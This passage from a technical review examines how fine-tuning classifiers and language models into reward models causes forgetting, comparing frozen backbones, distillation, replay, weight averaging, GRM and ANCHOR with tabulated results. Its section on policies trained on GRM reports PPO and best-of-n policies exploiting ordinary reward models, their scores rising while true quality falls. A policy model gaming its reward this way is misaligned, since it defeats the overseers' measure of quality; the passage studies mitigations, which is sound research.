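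The baselines in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) show a different pattern from these image classifiers, in which freezing the backbone lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar data and raised it elsewhere. The paper, by Yang, Ding and colleagues, nonetheless cites the work of Kumar and colleagues as its motivation. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained reward models on Gemma 2B, an instruction-tuned language model, using comparisons from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. They measured preference accuracy (in per cent) on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

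| Comparisons | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

The frozen backbone did worse in every comparison, including those out of distribution, even though its head was nonlinear and so more flexible than a linear probe. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are not enough to learn preferences. This is consistent with the theory, which favours freezing only when the features already suit the task, but we can't assume that the main result of Kumar and colleagues holds for reward models.

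Distortion may still reduce the benefit of fine-tuning. With 400,000 comparisons, fine-tuning added 8.3 points on Unified-Feedback but only 1.7 on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues' method, which keeps training the backbone to generate text, helped most on the out-of-distribution sets, as one would expect if it prevented distortion. None of the baselines started full fine-tuning from a trained head, so they don't isolate the effect of a random head. Yang and colleagues state that a separate experiment confirmed that effect on preference learning.

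They also started from a general language model rather than a classifier, and a classifier's features may suit preferences less well. Freezing the backbone would preserve the classifier perfectly, but these results suggest it could lower preference accuracy by several points.

### What CLIP lost when it learned to prefer descriptions

Neither of these experiments measured an old skill before and after preference training. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) did, and it reports the clearest measured trade-off found so far. A caption adds information to an image that the reader can see, whereas a description replaces the image for someone who can't. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the caption gives his name, the venue and the date, and the description mentions that he is playing an electric guitar. The study used Concadia, a dataset of 96,918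 images with both kinds of text. The original CLIP model scored the description higher for 49.4 per cent of images, about as often as chance.

CLIP can also classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on labelled examples of the classes. It compares an image with the text "An image of" followed by each possible label, and predicts the label that matches best. CLIP uses the same similarity score to classify images and to rank texts. It has no separate heads that could be orthogonal, so changing how it ranks texts can easily change how it classifies.

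Zur and colleagues trained CLIP with a cross-entropy loss over the scores of the two texts, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the description always as the winner. They compared full fine-tuning, which updated all of the model's roughly 150 million parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction W′, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes Wx + W′x. At rank 64, which they used with this loss, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 512 × 512 matrix instead of 262,144.

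An update's rank limits how many independent directions a layer's output can change in, but not how much the change interferes with classification. The rank-one update $s\,px^\top$ in the linear example was enough to flip a label.

They also tried a loss called IIT-DAS, short for interchange intervention training with distributed alignment search. It tries to confine the difference between descriptions and captions to a small part of the network, in four steps:

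1. CLIP scores an image with its caption.
2. CLIP scores the same image and caption again, but 256 learned directions in its tenth layer take the values they have when it processes the description.
3. Training pushes the second score above the first.
4. A mirrored version inserts the caption's values while CLIP processes the description, and training pushes that score down.

If this works, the other directions can still be used to match images with text, giving some of the separation that orthogonal heads would provide.

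With the ordinary loss, the tuned models preferred the description for about 90 per cent of Concadia images, compared with about 86 or 87 per cent for IIT-DAS with LoRA. The table shows how tuning affected zero-shot classification on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and the correlation between CLIP's scores and blind and low-vision users' overall ratings of image descriptions. For CIFAR-100, the ± values are 95 per cent intervals over five runs.

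| Training | CIFAR-100 F1, per cent | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary loss, full fine-tuning | 30.9 ± 25.0 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary loss, LoRA | 55.6 ± 2.5 | 0.29 |
| IIT-DAS, full fine-tuning | 42.8 ± 9.9 | 0.29 |
| IIT-DAS, LoRA | 53.7 ± 3.8 | 0.20 |

Full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss halved the F1 score on CIFAR-100, while LoRA lowered it by about six points for the same preference. The size of the first drop is very uncertain, with an interval from about 6 to 56 per cent. This instability is itself a problem, because a developer who trains one model can't count on getting an average result.

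LoRA did not fully protect the other two classification tasks either. The original model had an F1 of 76.4 per cent on Food101, which contains pictures of dishes, and 53.6 per cent on ImageNet. LoRA with the ordinary loss lost about ten points on each. On Food101, the difference between IIT-DAS with LoRA and the original model was within the margin of error. Averaged over the three tasks, the best compromise for IIT-DAS with LoRA kept about 82 per cent of CLIP's original performance, against 80 per cent for the ordinary loss with LoRA. This is a small gain for a drop of about four points on Concadia. At a given Concadia accuracy, combining the two losses did no better than the stronger one alone.

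IIT-DAS was more successful at its narrower aim of confining the distinction to 256 chosen directions, but confining a preference evidently doesn't guarantee that classification survives. Zur and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to CLIP's score and compared this with people's ratings of how easy the word is to picture. After IIT-DAS training, contributions that passed through the chosen directions had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings, and those that bypassed them had a correlation of 0.03. With the ordinary loss, the figures were 0.24 and 0.30.

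The choice of checkpoint also affected the results. Zur and colleagues trained for ten passes and chose the checkpoint in each run with the best weighted score, based 90 per cent on Concadia accuracy and 10 per cent on the classification tasks. Checkpoints chosen with more weight on classification had poor Concadia accuracy. Concadia accuracy levelled off early, but LoRA models seemed to recover some of their classification ability as training continued, so forgetting measured at a single checkpoint may not be permanent.

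Scores from all four fine-tuned models matched the ratings of blind and low-vision users better than the original CLIP's did, so the models gained something from fine-tuning despite the damage. The ratings came from only 16 people and covered 68 descriptions, which is too few to rank the methods. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of correlations with participants' ratings of how well they could picture the image. The highest correlation is 0.38 in one set, for LoRA with the ordinary loss, and 0.34 in the other, for full fine-tuning with IIT-DAS, both well above the original CLIP's 0.10.

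Unlike ordinary reward modelling, the experiment did not train on human choices. The description won every training pair because of the purpose it was written for. Human choices are less uniform, so their effects on the backbone might cancel out more often. Zur and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting scores, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about IIT-DAS from one model and one dataset.

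### Tuning only the later layers

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a larger version of CLIP on 645,090 human comparisons between images for the same prompt. Training updated only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, about four-fifths of one pass through the data.

Preference accuracy on Wu and colleagues' test set rose from 65.1 to 83.3 per cent. The second figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the training settings by accuracy on the same test set. Two annotators agreed with each other 78.1 per cent of the time, and one annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0 per cent of the time. The model also improved from 57.1 to 65.7 per cent on the test set of ImageReward, an earlier preference model.

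Varying the number of trainable image layers had surprisingly little effect, apart from freezing all of them:

| Trainable image layers | Preference accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 82.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 |
| 30 | 83.1 |

Training five layers came within a point of the best result, and freezing the whole text encoder lowered the result by only 0.4 points. CLIP could therefore learn these preferences with most of its layers unchanged. Zero-shot classification could still get worse, because it depends on the output of the last layers, which are the ones that change. Wu and colleagues do not report zero-shot classification accuracy after tuning, so their paper doesn't show whether it fell.

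### Predicting how much a model forgets

Developers often no longer have the classifier's original data, so it would help to predict forgetting from the new data alone. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a measure that does this for other kinds of model: the average KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big],$$

where x is an input from the new task, π₀ gives the output probabilities before fine-tuning and π gives them afterwards. It is large when fine-tuning has changed the model's outputs a great deal on the new task.

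In their small-scale experiment, they trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how well it still recognised the clothing. The KL divergence on digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The size of the weight changes accounted for much less (an R² of 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure), as did changes in internal activations (0.52 to 0.55). This fits the linear model, in which a large weight change does no harm if the heads are orthogonal.

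The relationship also held, though it was weaker (R² = 0.71), for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Forgetting was measured on general benchmarks.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed example answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own outputs. To check, they tested SimPO, which applies a logistic loss to fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, much as the Bradley-Terry loss does. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. Reward models also learn from fixed pairs, which is a reason to expect that they won't share reinforcement learning's advantage.

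But Shenfeld and colleagues did not test reward models. A scalar reward model outputs a score, not a distribution over classes, so to apply their measure, a developer would have to keep the old classification head and track its probabilities on the preference data. If the head's probability that a response is safe fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the divergence for that response would be 0.12; a fall to 0.5 would make it 0.37. Monitoring the divergence takes little compute, but nobody has shown that it predicts how well the classifier does on its original test set. In the linear model, it would detect overlap between the heads but could overstate the damage if the classifier's original inputs have little in common with the preference data, because the class scores for those inputs would barely change.

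*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a case study of classification to examine a related question, whether a model can forget even when every new training example is correct. The model chooses among several ways of expressing each of two answers. For example, "4" and "four" have the same meaning, but a teacher may favour one of them. The model's prediction is the meaning of whichever expression scores highest.

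Suppose both expressions of the right answer score 1 and both expressions of the wrong answer score 0.5, so the model gives the right answer. If it then learns a stylistic preference that moves the wrong answer's scores to 1.5 and −0.5, their average is still 0.5, but the model now gives the wrong answer because one of its expressions has the highest score.

Liang and colleagues proved that supervised training can cause such errors on a task the model had mastered, if the new inputs have a nonzero average and the teacher's stylistic preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness causes none under the same idealised conditions, because it rewards all correct phrasings equally. In simulations with eight successive tasks, supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning at every learning rate they tried. However,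 the theoretical errors vanish if supervised training on the new task continues long enough with small steps.

People often choose between responses in the same class based on tone or phrasing, so something similar could happen to a safety classifier. But the study trained no reward model, and its mechanism depends on picking the highest-scoring expression, which a classifier with a single safety score doesn't do. For such a classifier, the risk comes more directly from the overlap between the two heads, as in the linear model.

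## Ways to limit the damage during fine-tuning

A developer can protect a classifier during preference training by freezing its backbone, penalising changes in its outputs or weights, or continuing to train on the old class labels. They can also fine-tune as usual and average the old and new weights afterwards. In this table, L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_class is the loss on class labels, θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after preference training, and λ is the strength of a penalty.

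| Method | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | Minimise L_pref by training the reward head only | Cheaper than full fine-tuning |
| Distillation | Minimise L_pref + λ KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the preference data | One pass of the old classifier over those data |
| Replay | Minimise L_pref + λ L_class, with L_class computed on stored examples | Storing the old data and training on them again |
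| Pull towards the old weights | Minimise L_pref + λ‖θ − θ₀‖² | A second copy of the weights in memory |
| Weight averaging | Fine-tune as usual, then use (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ | Storing the old weights and testing each α |

Distillation trains the model to match the old classifier's probabilities π₀ on the preference data, to limit the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured. The developer needs neither the old data nor new labels. A classifier outputs only a few numbers per response, which the developer can compute once and store. Pulling the weights back towards their old values is cruder because it penalises changes to every weight equally, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

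Replay uses the same loss as joint training but starts from a trained classifier. Each comparison contains two responses, so replaying one labelled response of similar length with each comparison increases training compute by about half.

The linear example from the previous section shows how these methods differ. There, a preference update raised the reward of input x from 2 to 3.5 but lowered the class score of input z from 1 to −0.2, which changed its label from safe to unsafe. Suppose the developer follows this update with a distillation step that returns the class score of x to its old value, or with a replay step that returns the class score of z to its old value:

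| Remedy | Reward of x | Class score of z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Averaging old and new weights equally | 2.75 | 0.4 |
| Distillation on x | 2.75 | 1 |
| Replay of z | 3.02 | 1 |

Averaging undoes half of every change made by fine-tuning, good or bad. Distillation loses as much reward as averaging but fully restores z without using it, because fine-tuning damaged z through the features it shares with x. Replay keeps the most reward because it corrects z directly, but it requires having z.

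Freezing the backbone looks even better in this example, because training only the head can raise the reward of x to 3.5 and leave the class score of z at 1. A new head is enough for one input, but with thousands of comparisons, a frozen backbone fails if its features lack something that people's choices depend on.

### Keeping the ability to generate text

A developer who starts from a language model can preserve its ability to generate text instead of its class labels. Yang and colleagues do this with the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which keeps the head that predicts the next token and adds a reward head on the same features. Its combined loss is

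$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}},$$

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss and α is 0.01 by default. They tested three versions of the regulariser L_reg, each an average over the training comparisons:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

$$L_{\text{DPO-noref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi(y_r|x)}\right)$$

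$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c|x)\big)$$

Here π is the probability the language head gives a whole response, π_ref is the original model's probability, and β is 0.1. The DPO (direct preference optimisation) version trains the language head to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the original model does. The version without a reference model saves the memory a second model would occupy. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version only makes the chosen response more likely, and requires the least computation.

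Even with a weight of 0.01, the SFT regulariser can account for about a quarter of the total loss. For example, if the language head gives a chosen response a log probability of −100, about what a 100-token response gets at a probability of 0.37 per token, the SFT loss is 10. After weighting, this contributes 0.10 to the total, while a pair with a score gap of 1 contributes 0.31.

Yang and colleagues derive these terms from an adversarial objective. The reward model minimises its usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a multiple of the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could obtain from it, which discourages scores that a policy could exploit. The best policy for a given reward is π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)e^{r(x,y)/β}, and rewriting the reward in terms of π* turns the Bradley-Terry loss into the DPO loss. The second term becomes the SFT loss if the chosen responses have an average reward of zero,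 which is acceptable to assume because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect preferences. Yang and colleagues then replace π* with a separate language head, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

The main experiments used Gemma 2B with LoRA. This table gives preference accuracy, in per cent, for GRM with the SFT regulariser:

| Comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
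|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

These results suggest that keeping the backbone closer to its original state does not simply lower accuracy on familiar data and raise it elsewhere. With 400,000 comparisons, the frozen backbone in the previous section was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all three test sets, and ordinary fine-tuning was less accurate than GRM on all three. GRM lets the backbone change but also trains it on a second objective. Similarly, when α was varied, accuracy on the out-of-distribution sets was worse at 0 and 0.1 than at values in between.

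The regulariser helped most when data were scarce. GRM scored higher on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 comparisons than ordinary fine-tuning did with 400,000. The three versions of the regulariser performed about equally with 400,000 comparisons. With 40,000, the SFT version reached 78.7 per cent on HHH-Alignment, the version without a reference model 76.6 and the DPO version 71.6. Averaging the scores of three separately trained reward models also helped, reaching 76.8 with 400,000 comparisons and 72.2 with 40,000, but it takes three times as much training.

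Yang and colleagues argue that their results at 8,000 comparisons confirm feature distortion. Freezing beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, but the two were level on MT-Bench. Like the larger runs, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a random head, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

GRM's default reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the ordinary baseline has a linear head, so the regulariser may not account for all of the improvement in the table. A version of GRM with a linear head removes this difference. On RewardBench, it raised the average accuracy for Gemma 2B from 68.2 to 71.5 per cent with 400,000 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the average rose from 76.3 to 79.5 per cent with 400,000 comparisons and from 68.2 to 78.3 per cent with 40,000. Most of the gain with 400,000 comparisons came from reasoning questions, and accuracy on safety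 questions did not improve (86.7 per cent for the baseline and 86.3 per cent for GRM).

None of these benchmarks measures retained classification performance. GRM started from general language models and its regulariser preserves text generation, so a safety classifier trained this way could still lose classification accuracy. The closest equivalent for a classifier would replace the language loss with a distillation loss from the original classification head. GRM's results suggest that adding this loss need not lower preference accuracy, but they may not carry over, because judging responses has more in common with generating good ones than with labelling toxicity.

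### Policies trained on GRM

Yang and colleagues also tested whether better preference accuracy led to better policies. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the "gold" standard for response quality. They used it to label 20,000 comparisons, then trained new reward models from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on them. They used the new models to select responses or train policies, and scored the resulting responses to 1,000 held-out prompts with the gold model.

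The best-of-n experiments increased n from 1 to 405. The divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5 for n = 405. Beyond a divergence of 4, or roughly 150 samples, the responses chosen by some of the ordinary reward models stopped improving or got worse, even though the scores those models gave kept rising. The responses chosen by GRM kept improving. With the 7B reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the ordinary model.

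PPO exploited the ordinary reward models more. The researchers trained the policy, Gemma 2B, for one pass over 20,000 examples. With ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward model's own score rose, whereas both rose together with GRM. When the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the training labels at random, the policy trained with GRM still reached a gold score above 1 without a significant decline.

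This is good evidence that the regulariser reduces over-optimisation, but the PPO comparison used a KL coefficient of zero. Developers normally use the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, so GRM's advantage could be smaller in ordinary use. The judge was also a model from the same data source as the reward models, so people might not see the same improvement.

### Other designs with a language head

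Training a scorer to generate text as well predates GRM. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained correctness checkers to write solutions as well as grade them, and the checkers graded worse without this language-modelling loss. These checkers learned from labels on single solutions, so the benefit isn't limited to models trained on comparisons. *HAF-RM* (2024) combines the reward loss with a preference loss on the language head, much like the DPO version of GRM.

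In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović aim to keep a language model useful as a policy while it learns to score answers. Their 551-million-parameter model generates several answers and chooses among them with its own reward head, called a direct preference head, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They give equal weight to a DPO loss on the language head and a loss on the reward head, and pull all the parameters towards their earlier values.

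The reward loss they preferred treats each response separately. With scores r_w for the preferred response and r_l for the other, it is

$$-\big[(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(r_w)+\epsilon\log\sigma(-r_w)\big]-\big[\epsilon\log\sigma(r_l)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(-r_l)\big].$$

At ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when preferred responses score 2.2 and rejected ones score −2.2. It is a classification loss with the classes "preferred" and "not preferred", so it fixes the zero point of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not. If the same response wins one comparison and loses another, the loss pushes its score toward both 2.2 and −2.2.

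GLUE is a set of language tasks, most of which involve classification. Before preference training, the model averaged 72.0 on eight of these tasks, using its language head to choose the answers. After training, the language head averaged 77.0 and the reward head 78.6. The reward head ranked the possible answers to each question, so it needed no threshold.

Preference training therefore improved classification here, which is unsurprising because Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović made the preference pairs from GLUE's own training examples, matching each correct answer with a wrong one. This amounts to replay. A ninth GLUE task, which they left out of training, provides a small check. The language head scored 38.4 per cent on it before preference training and 37.7 per cent after. Replay, a language loss and a pull towards the old weights together evidently protected the model, but the result doesn't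 show which of the three was responsible.

### Learning a new preference without losing the old one

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied whether reward models forget general preferences when they learn specialised ones. They first trained the models on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then fine-tuned them on the preferences of a particular field. To create the specialised data, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. A reward model for business, for example, learned to prefer the manager's answer to the others. The four fields together had about 52,000 comparisons.

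They added a language-modelling loss on the preferred responses, so that the total was L_pref + μL_LM. They also tried using more general comparisons in the first stage, drawn from two further datasets. The table gives accuracy on the specialised preferences, averaged over the four fields, for reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA:

| General comparisons used first | Loss on specialised data | Accuracy, per cent |
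|---|---|---|
| None | Preference only | 77.9 |
| Helpful and harmless | Preference only | 83.1 |
| Helpful and harmless | Preference and language (μ = 0.1) | 82.9 |
| Helpful, harmless and two more datasets | Preference only | 82.2 |

General preference training raised specialised accuracy by about five points, so training on one scoring task can help with a later one. Adding the language loss at μ = 0.1 barely affected performance on the specialised task and clearly reduced the loss of general accuracy. At μ = 1, the model retained even more general accuracy but learned the new preferences noticeably less well. Using more general data in the first stage also reduced forgetting, but lowered accuracy by about a point. The model did not see the general data again during specialised training, so this method is not replay.

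The starting model also mattered. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 example answers, lost general accuracy faster than LLaMA in all four fields and reached only 80.4 per cent accuracy on the specialised preferences. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to those examples. A classifier trained for too long on narrow labels could overfit in the same way.

The specialised task was artificial. A poet's answer and a manager's answer to the same question differ obviously in style, so a reward model could learn the preference from vocabulary alone. Real disagreements within a profession are subtler, and learning them might require larger changes to the backbone.

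Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced a more ordinary version of the problem in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, when they trained models at OpenAI to summarise books over many rounds of new comparisons. They normally trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but also tried starting from the previous reward model and training only on the new ones. The second method saved compute, but they couldn't tell whether it was better or worse. The rounds all involved the same kind of task, so there was less to forget than when a classifier learns preferences.

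The same team tried something closer to starting from a classifier. Labellers had marked where summaries were inaccurate, incoherent or missing important events, but training on these labels before training the reward model did not help. The team calls the attempt "very exploratory" and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, although the labels were closely related to the preference being modelled.

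### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs, then took a weighted average of the original weights θ₀ and the tuned weights θ₁, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. They compared accuracy on ImageNet with average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual settings.

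| Model | ImageNet, per cent | Five other test sets, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The average beat both models on both measures. In the linear example, averaging could only give a result between those of the two models, so deep networks can do better than that example suggests. Averaging adds no computation during training or use, and testing another value of α requires no new training run. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no other information. They also tried adding a penalty during training to keep the weights close to the original ones, but no penalty strength matched the best averages.

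Averaging two networks' weights works only if the weights are compatible. An average of two networks trained separately from random weights is usually no better than guessing. Fine-tuning seems to keep a network close enough to its starting point for an average of the two to work. Wortsman and colleagues also point out that the starting model must already be able to do the task, as CLIP can.

A classifier turned into a reward model meets that condition for only one of its two tasks, because the old weights can classify but were never trained to work with the new reward head. As α falls from 1 to 0, classification should recover, but preference accuracy may collapse. A developer who has the old test set and some held-out comparisons can plot both accuracies against α and look for a value where both are acceptable.

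Published uses of weight averaging in reward models combine networks other than classifiers. *WARM* (2024) averages the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point into a single network, but Yang and colleagues note that training several reward models may be too expensive at large scale. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned on a specialised field such as mathematics, which adds knowledge of the field without collecting comparisons in it. DogeRM is closer to the classifier case because it combines a reward model with a network that has a different skill, although that skill is generating text rather than classification.

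### When the preference data change

Protecting a model's features should matter most when the model is used on preference data unlike its training set. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

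The researchers split each preference dataset in two. They trained a small reward model, such as Llama 3.2 1B, on one half with its original labels, then used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on the newly labelled half. They did this for three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, using both Llama and Qwen models, and tested every model on the dataset it had trained on and on the other two of the same kind.

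Accuracy fell sharply when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 in the ordinary way scored 75.7 per cent on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing gives 50. Poor labels were not the main reason, since the same model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.3 per cent on HelpSteer3 and still only 61.0 on the Anthropic data. One trained on Anthropic's own labels reached 72.6 on the Anthropic data. Averaged over all transfers, changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with original labels, and using the small model's labels lowered it by another 1.2.

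The paper's title overstates how often gains disappear. With ordinary training, the large model matched or beat its small teacher on 23 of the 24 transfers and trailed by 0.04 points on the other. But the gains varied a great deal, and the size of the in-distribution gain was a poor guide to the size of the gain on other datasets. For example, a Llama model that beat its teacher by 3.1 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data was no better than the teacher on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

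To preserve useful features, Le and colleagues add a penalty on changes in the final layer:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - h_t^{(0)}\|^2,$$

summed over the two responses in each comparison. Here h_t is the vector of d features at token t of a response with T tokens, and h_t^{(0)} is the same vector in a frozen copy of the starting model. They call the method ANCHOR. Computing the frozen copy's features increased training time by 14 per cent in a representative run, with no extra cost when the finished model scores responses.

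They compared ANCHOR with several other remedies on Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over the small teacher:

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.75 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| LoRA at half the rank | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
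| Pull towards the old weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every remedy improved both transfers, and most also improved accuracy on HelpSteer3. As with GRM, limiting change did not require giving up in-distribution accuracy. ANCHOR worked best with the weakest of three penalties, which let the features move furthest from the original.

Weight averaging did much worse here than it had with CLIP. At α = 0.5, the value Wortsman and colleagues recommend, accuracy on HelpSteer3 was about 57 per cent, 17 points below the teacher's, and at α = 0.25 it was close to guessing. This is probably because the original Llama model couldn't score preferences, so moving the weights towards it removed that ability as well as the damage. A reward model built from a classifier would have the same problem unless the classifier already ranked responses well. Pulling the weights back towards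 the original during training avoids this, because the network can adjust its remaining changes to keep the preference loss low.

The HelpSteer3 comparison is favorable to ANCHOR because Le and colleagues chose the penalty strength on that dataset, and ANCHOR's advantage was smaller elsewhere. Across all 24 transfers, ANCHOR brought the large model on average about 0.9 points closer than ordinary training did to a model trained on the target dataset's own labels. It beat ordinary training on 17 or 18 of the transfers; two tables in the paper differ slightly. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and neither stronger penalties nor a different layer fixed this.

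A linear probe gives some evidence that ANCHOR preserves information as intended. Le and colleagues froze the backbones trained on HelpSteer3 and trained new heads on the dataset's original labels. With ANCHOR, the probe reached 75.2 per cent on HelpSteer3 and 60.0 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 71.1 and 55.1 after ordinary training. The probe predicted preferences, so it doesn't test whether class information survived.

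A developer could use an old classifier as the frozen copy instead of a general language model. If the old classification head is linear with weights c, preference training changes a response's class score by c·(h − h^{(0)}), where h^{(0)} and h are the response's features before and after training. Keeping the features close to their original values therefore also keeps the class score close to its original value. This protects the classifier only on responses like those in the preference data, and it restricts all the features, including those the classifier doesn't use. Distilling the class probabilities instead would let preference training change those unused features freely.

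Le and colleagues tested the Llama reward models with best-of-4 sampling on UltraFeedback prompts, but did not train policies. The model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses 48.9 per cent of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2 per cent with ordinary training. ANCHOR's average gain across three training datasets was 2.2 percentage points.

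## Training on labels and preferences at the same time

Joint training never produces a finished classifier for preference training to damage. The developer starts from a general pretrained model and minimises both losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}.$$

The weight λ and the mix of data both determine how much the class labels count. If the training code adds up the losses in a batch with nine labelled responses for every comparison, the effective weight on the labels is 9λ.

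### When the two losses agree

Let g_p and g_c be the gradients of the preference loss and the classification loss with respect to the shared weights. A small step of size η against the combined gradient changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{pref}} = -\eta\big(\|g_p\|^2 + \lambda\, g_p \cdot g_c\big), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{class}} = -\eta\big(\lambda \|g_c\|^2 + g_p \cdot g_c\big).$$

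If g_p·g_c is positive, both losses fall for any positive λ. If it is negative, following either gradient alone raises the other loss, and both losses fall only if λ lies between |g_p·g_c|/‖g_c‖² and ‖g_p‖²/|g_p·g_c|. This range exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

The product is negative in the earlier linear example, where a preference update flipped a label. A preference step of size s raised the reward of input x by 5s and lowered the class score of the safe input z by 4s. A label step of the same size would raise the class score of z by 10s and lower the reward of x by 4s. With weight λ on the label step, the two steps together change the reward by (5 − 4λ)s and the class score by (10λ − 4)s, so both rise if λ is between 0.4 and 1.25. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the reward goes from 2 to 2.9 and the class score from 1 to 1.3, compared with 3.5 and −0.2 after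 the preference step alone.

In a real network the acceptable range changes from batch to batch, so a fixed λ can't guarantee that both losses always fall.

Some designs use a single score for both tasks, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Whether the losses agree then depends on the pair:

| Pair | Ranking loss | Label loss | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe, one unsafe; people prefer the safe one | Raises the safe one, lowers the unsafe one | The same | None |
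| Both safe | Raises the preferred one, lowers the other | Raises both | On the other one |
| Both unsafe | Raises the preferred one, lowers the other | Lowers both | On the preferred one |
| One safe, one unsafe; people prefer the unsafe one | Raises the unsafe one, lowers the safe one | The reverse | On both |

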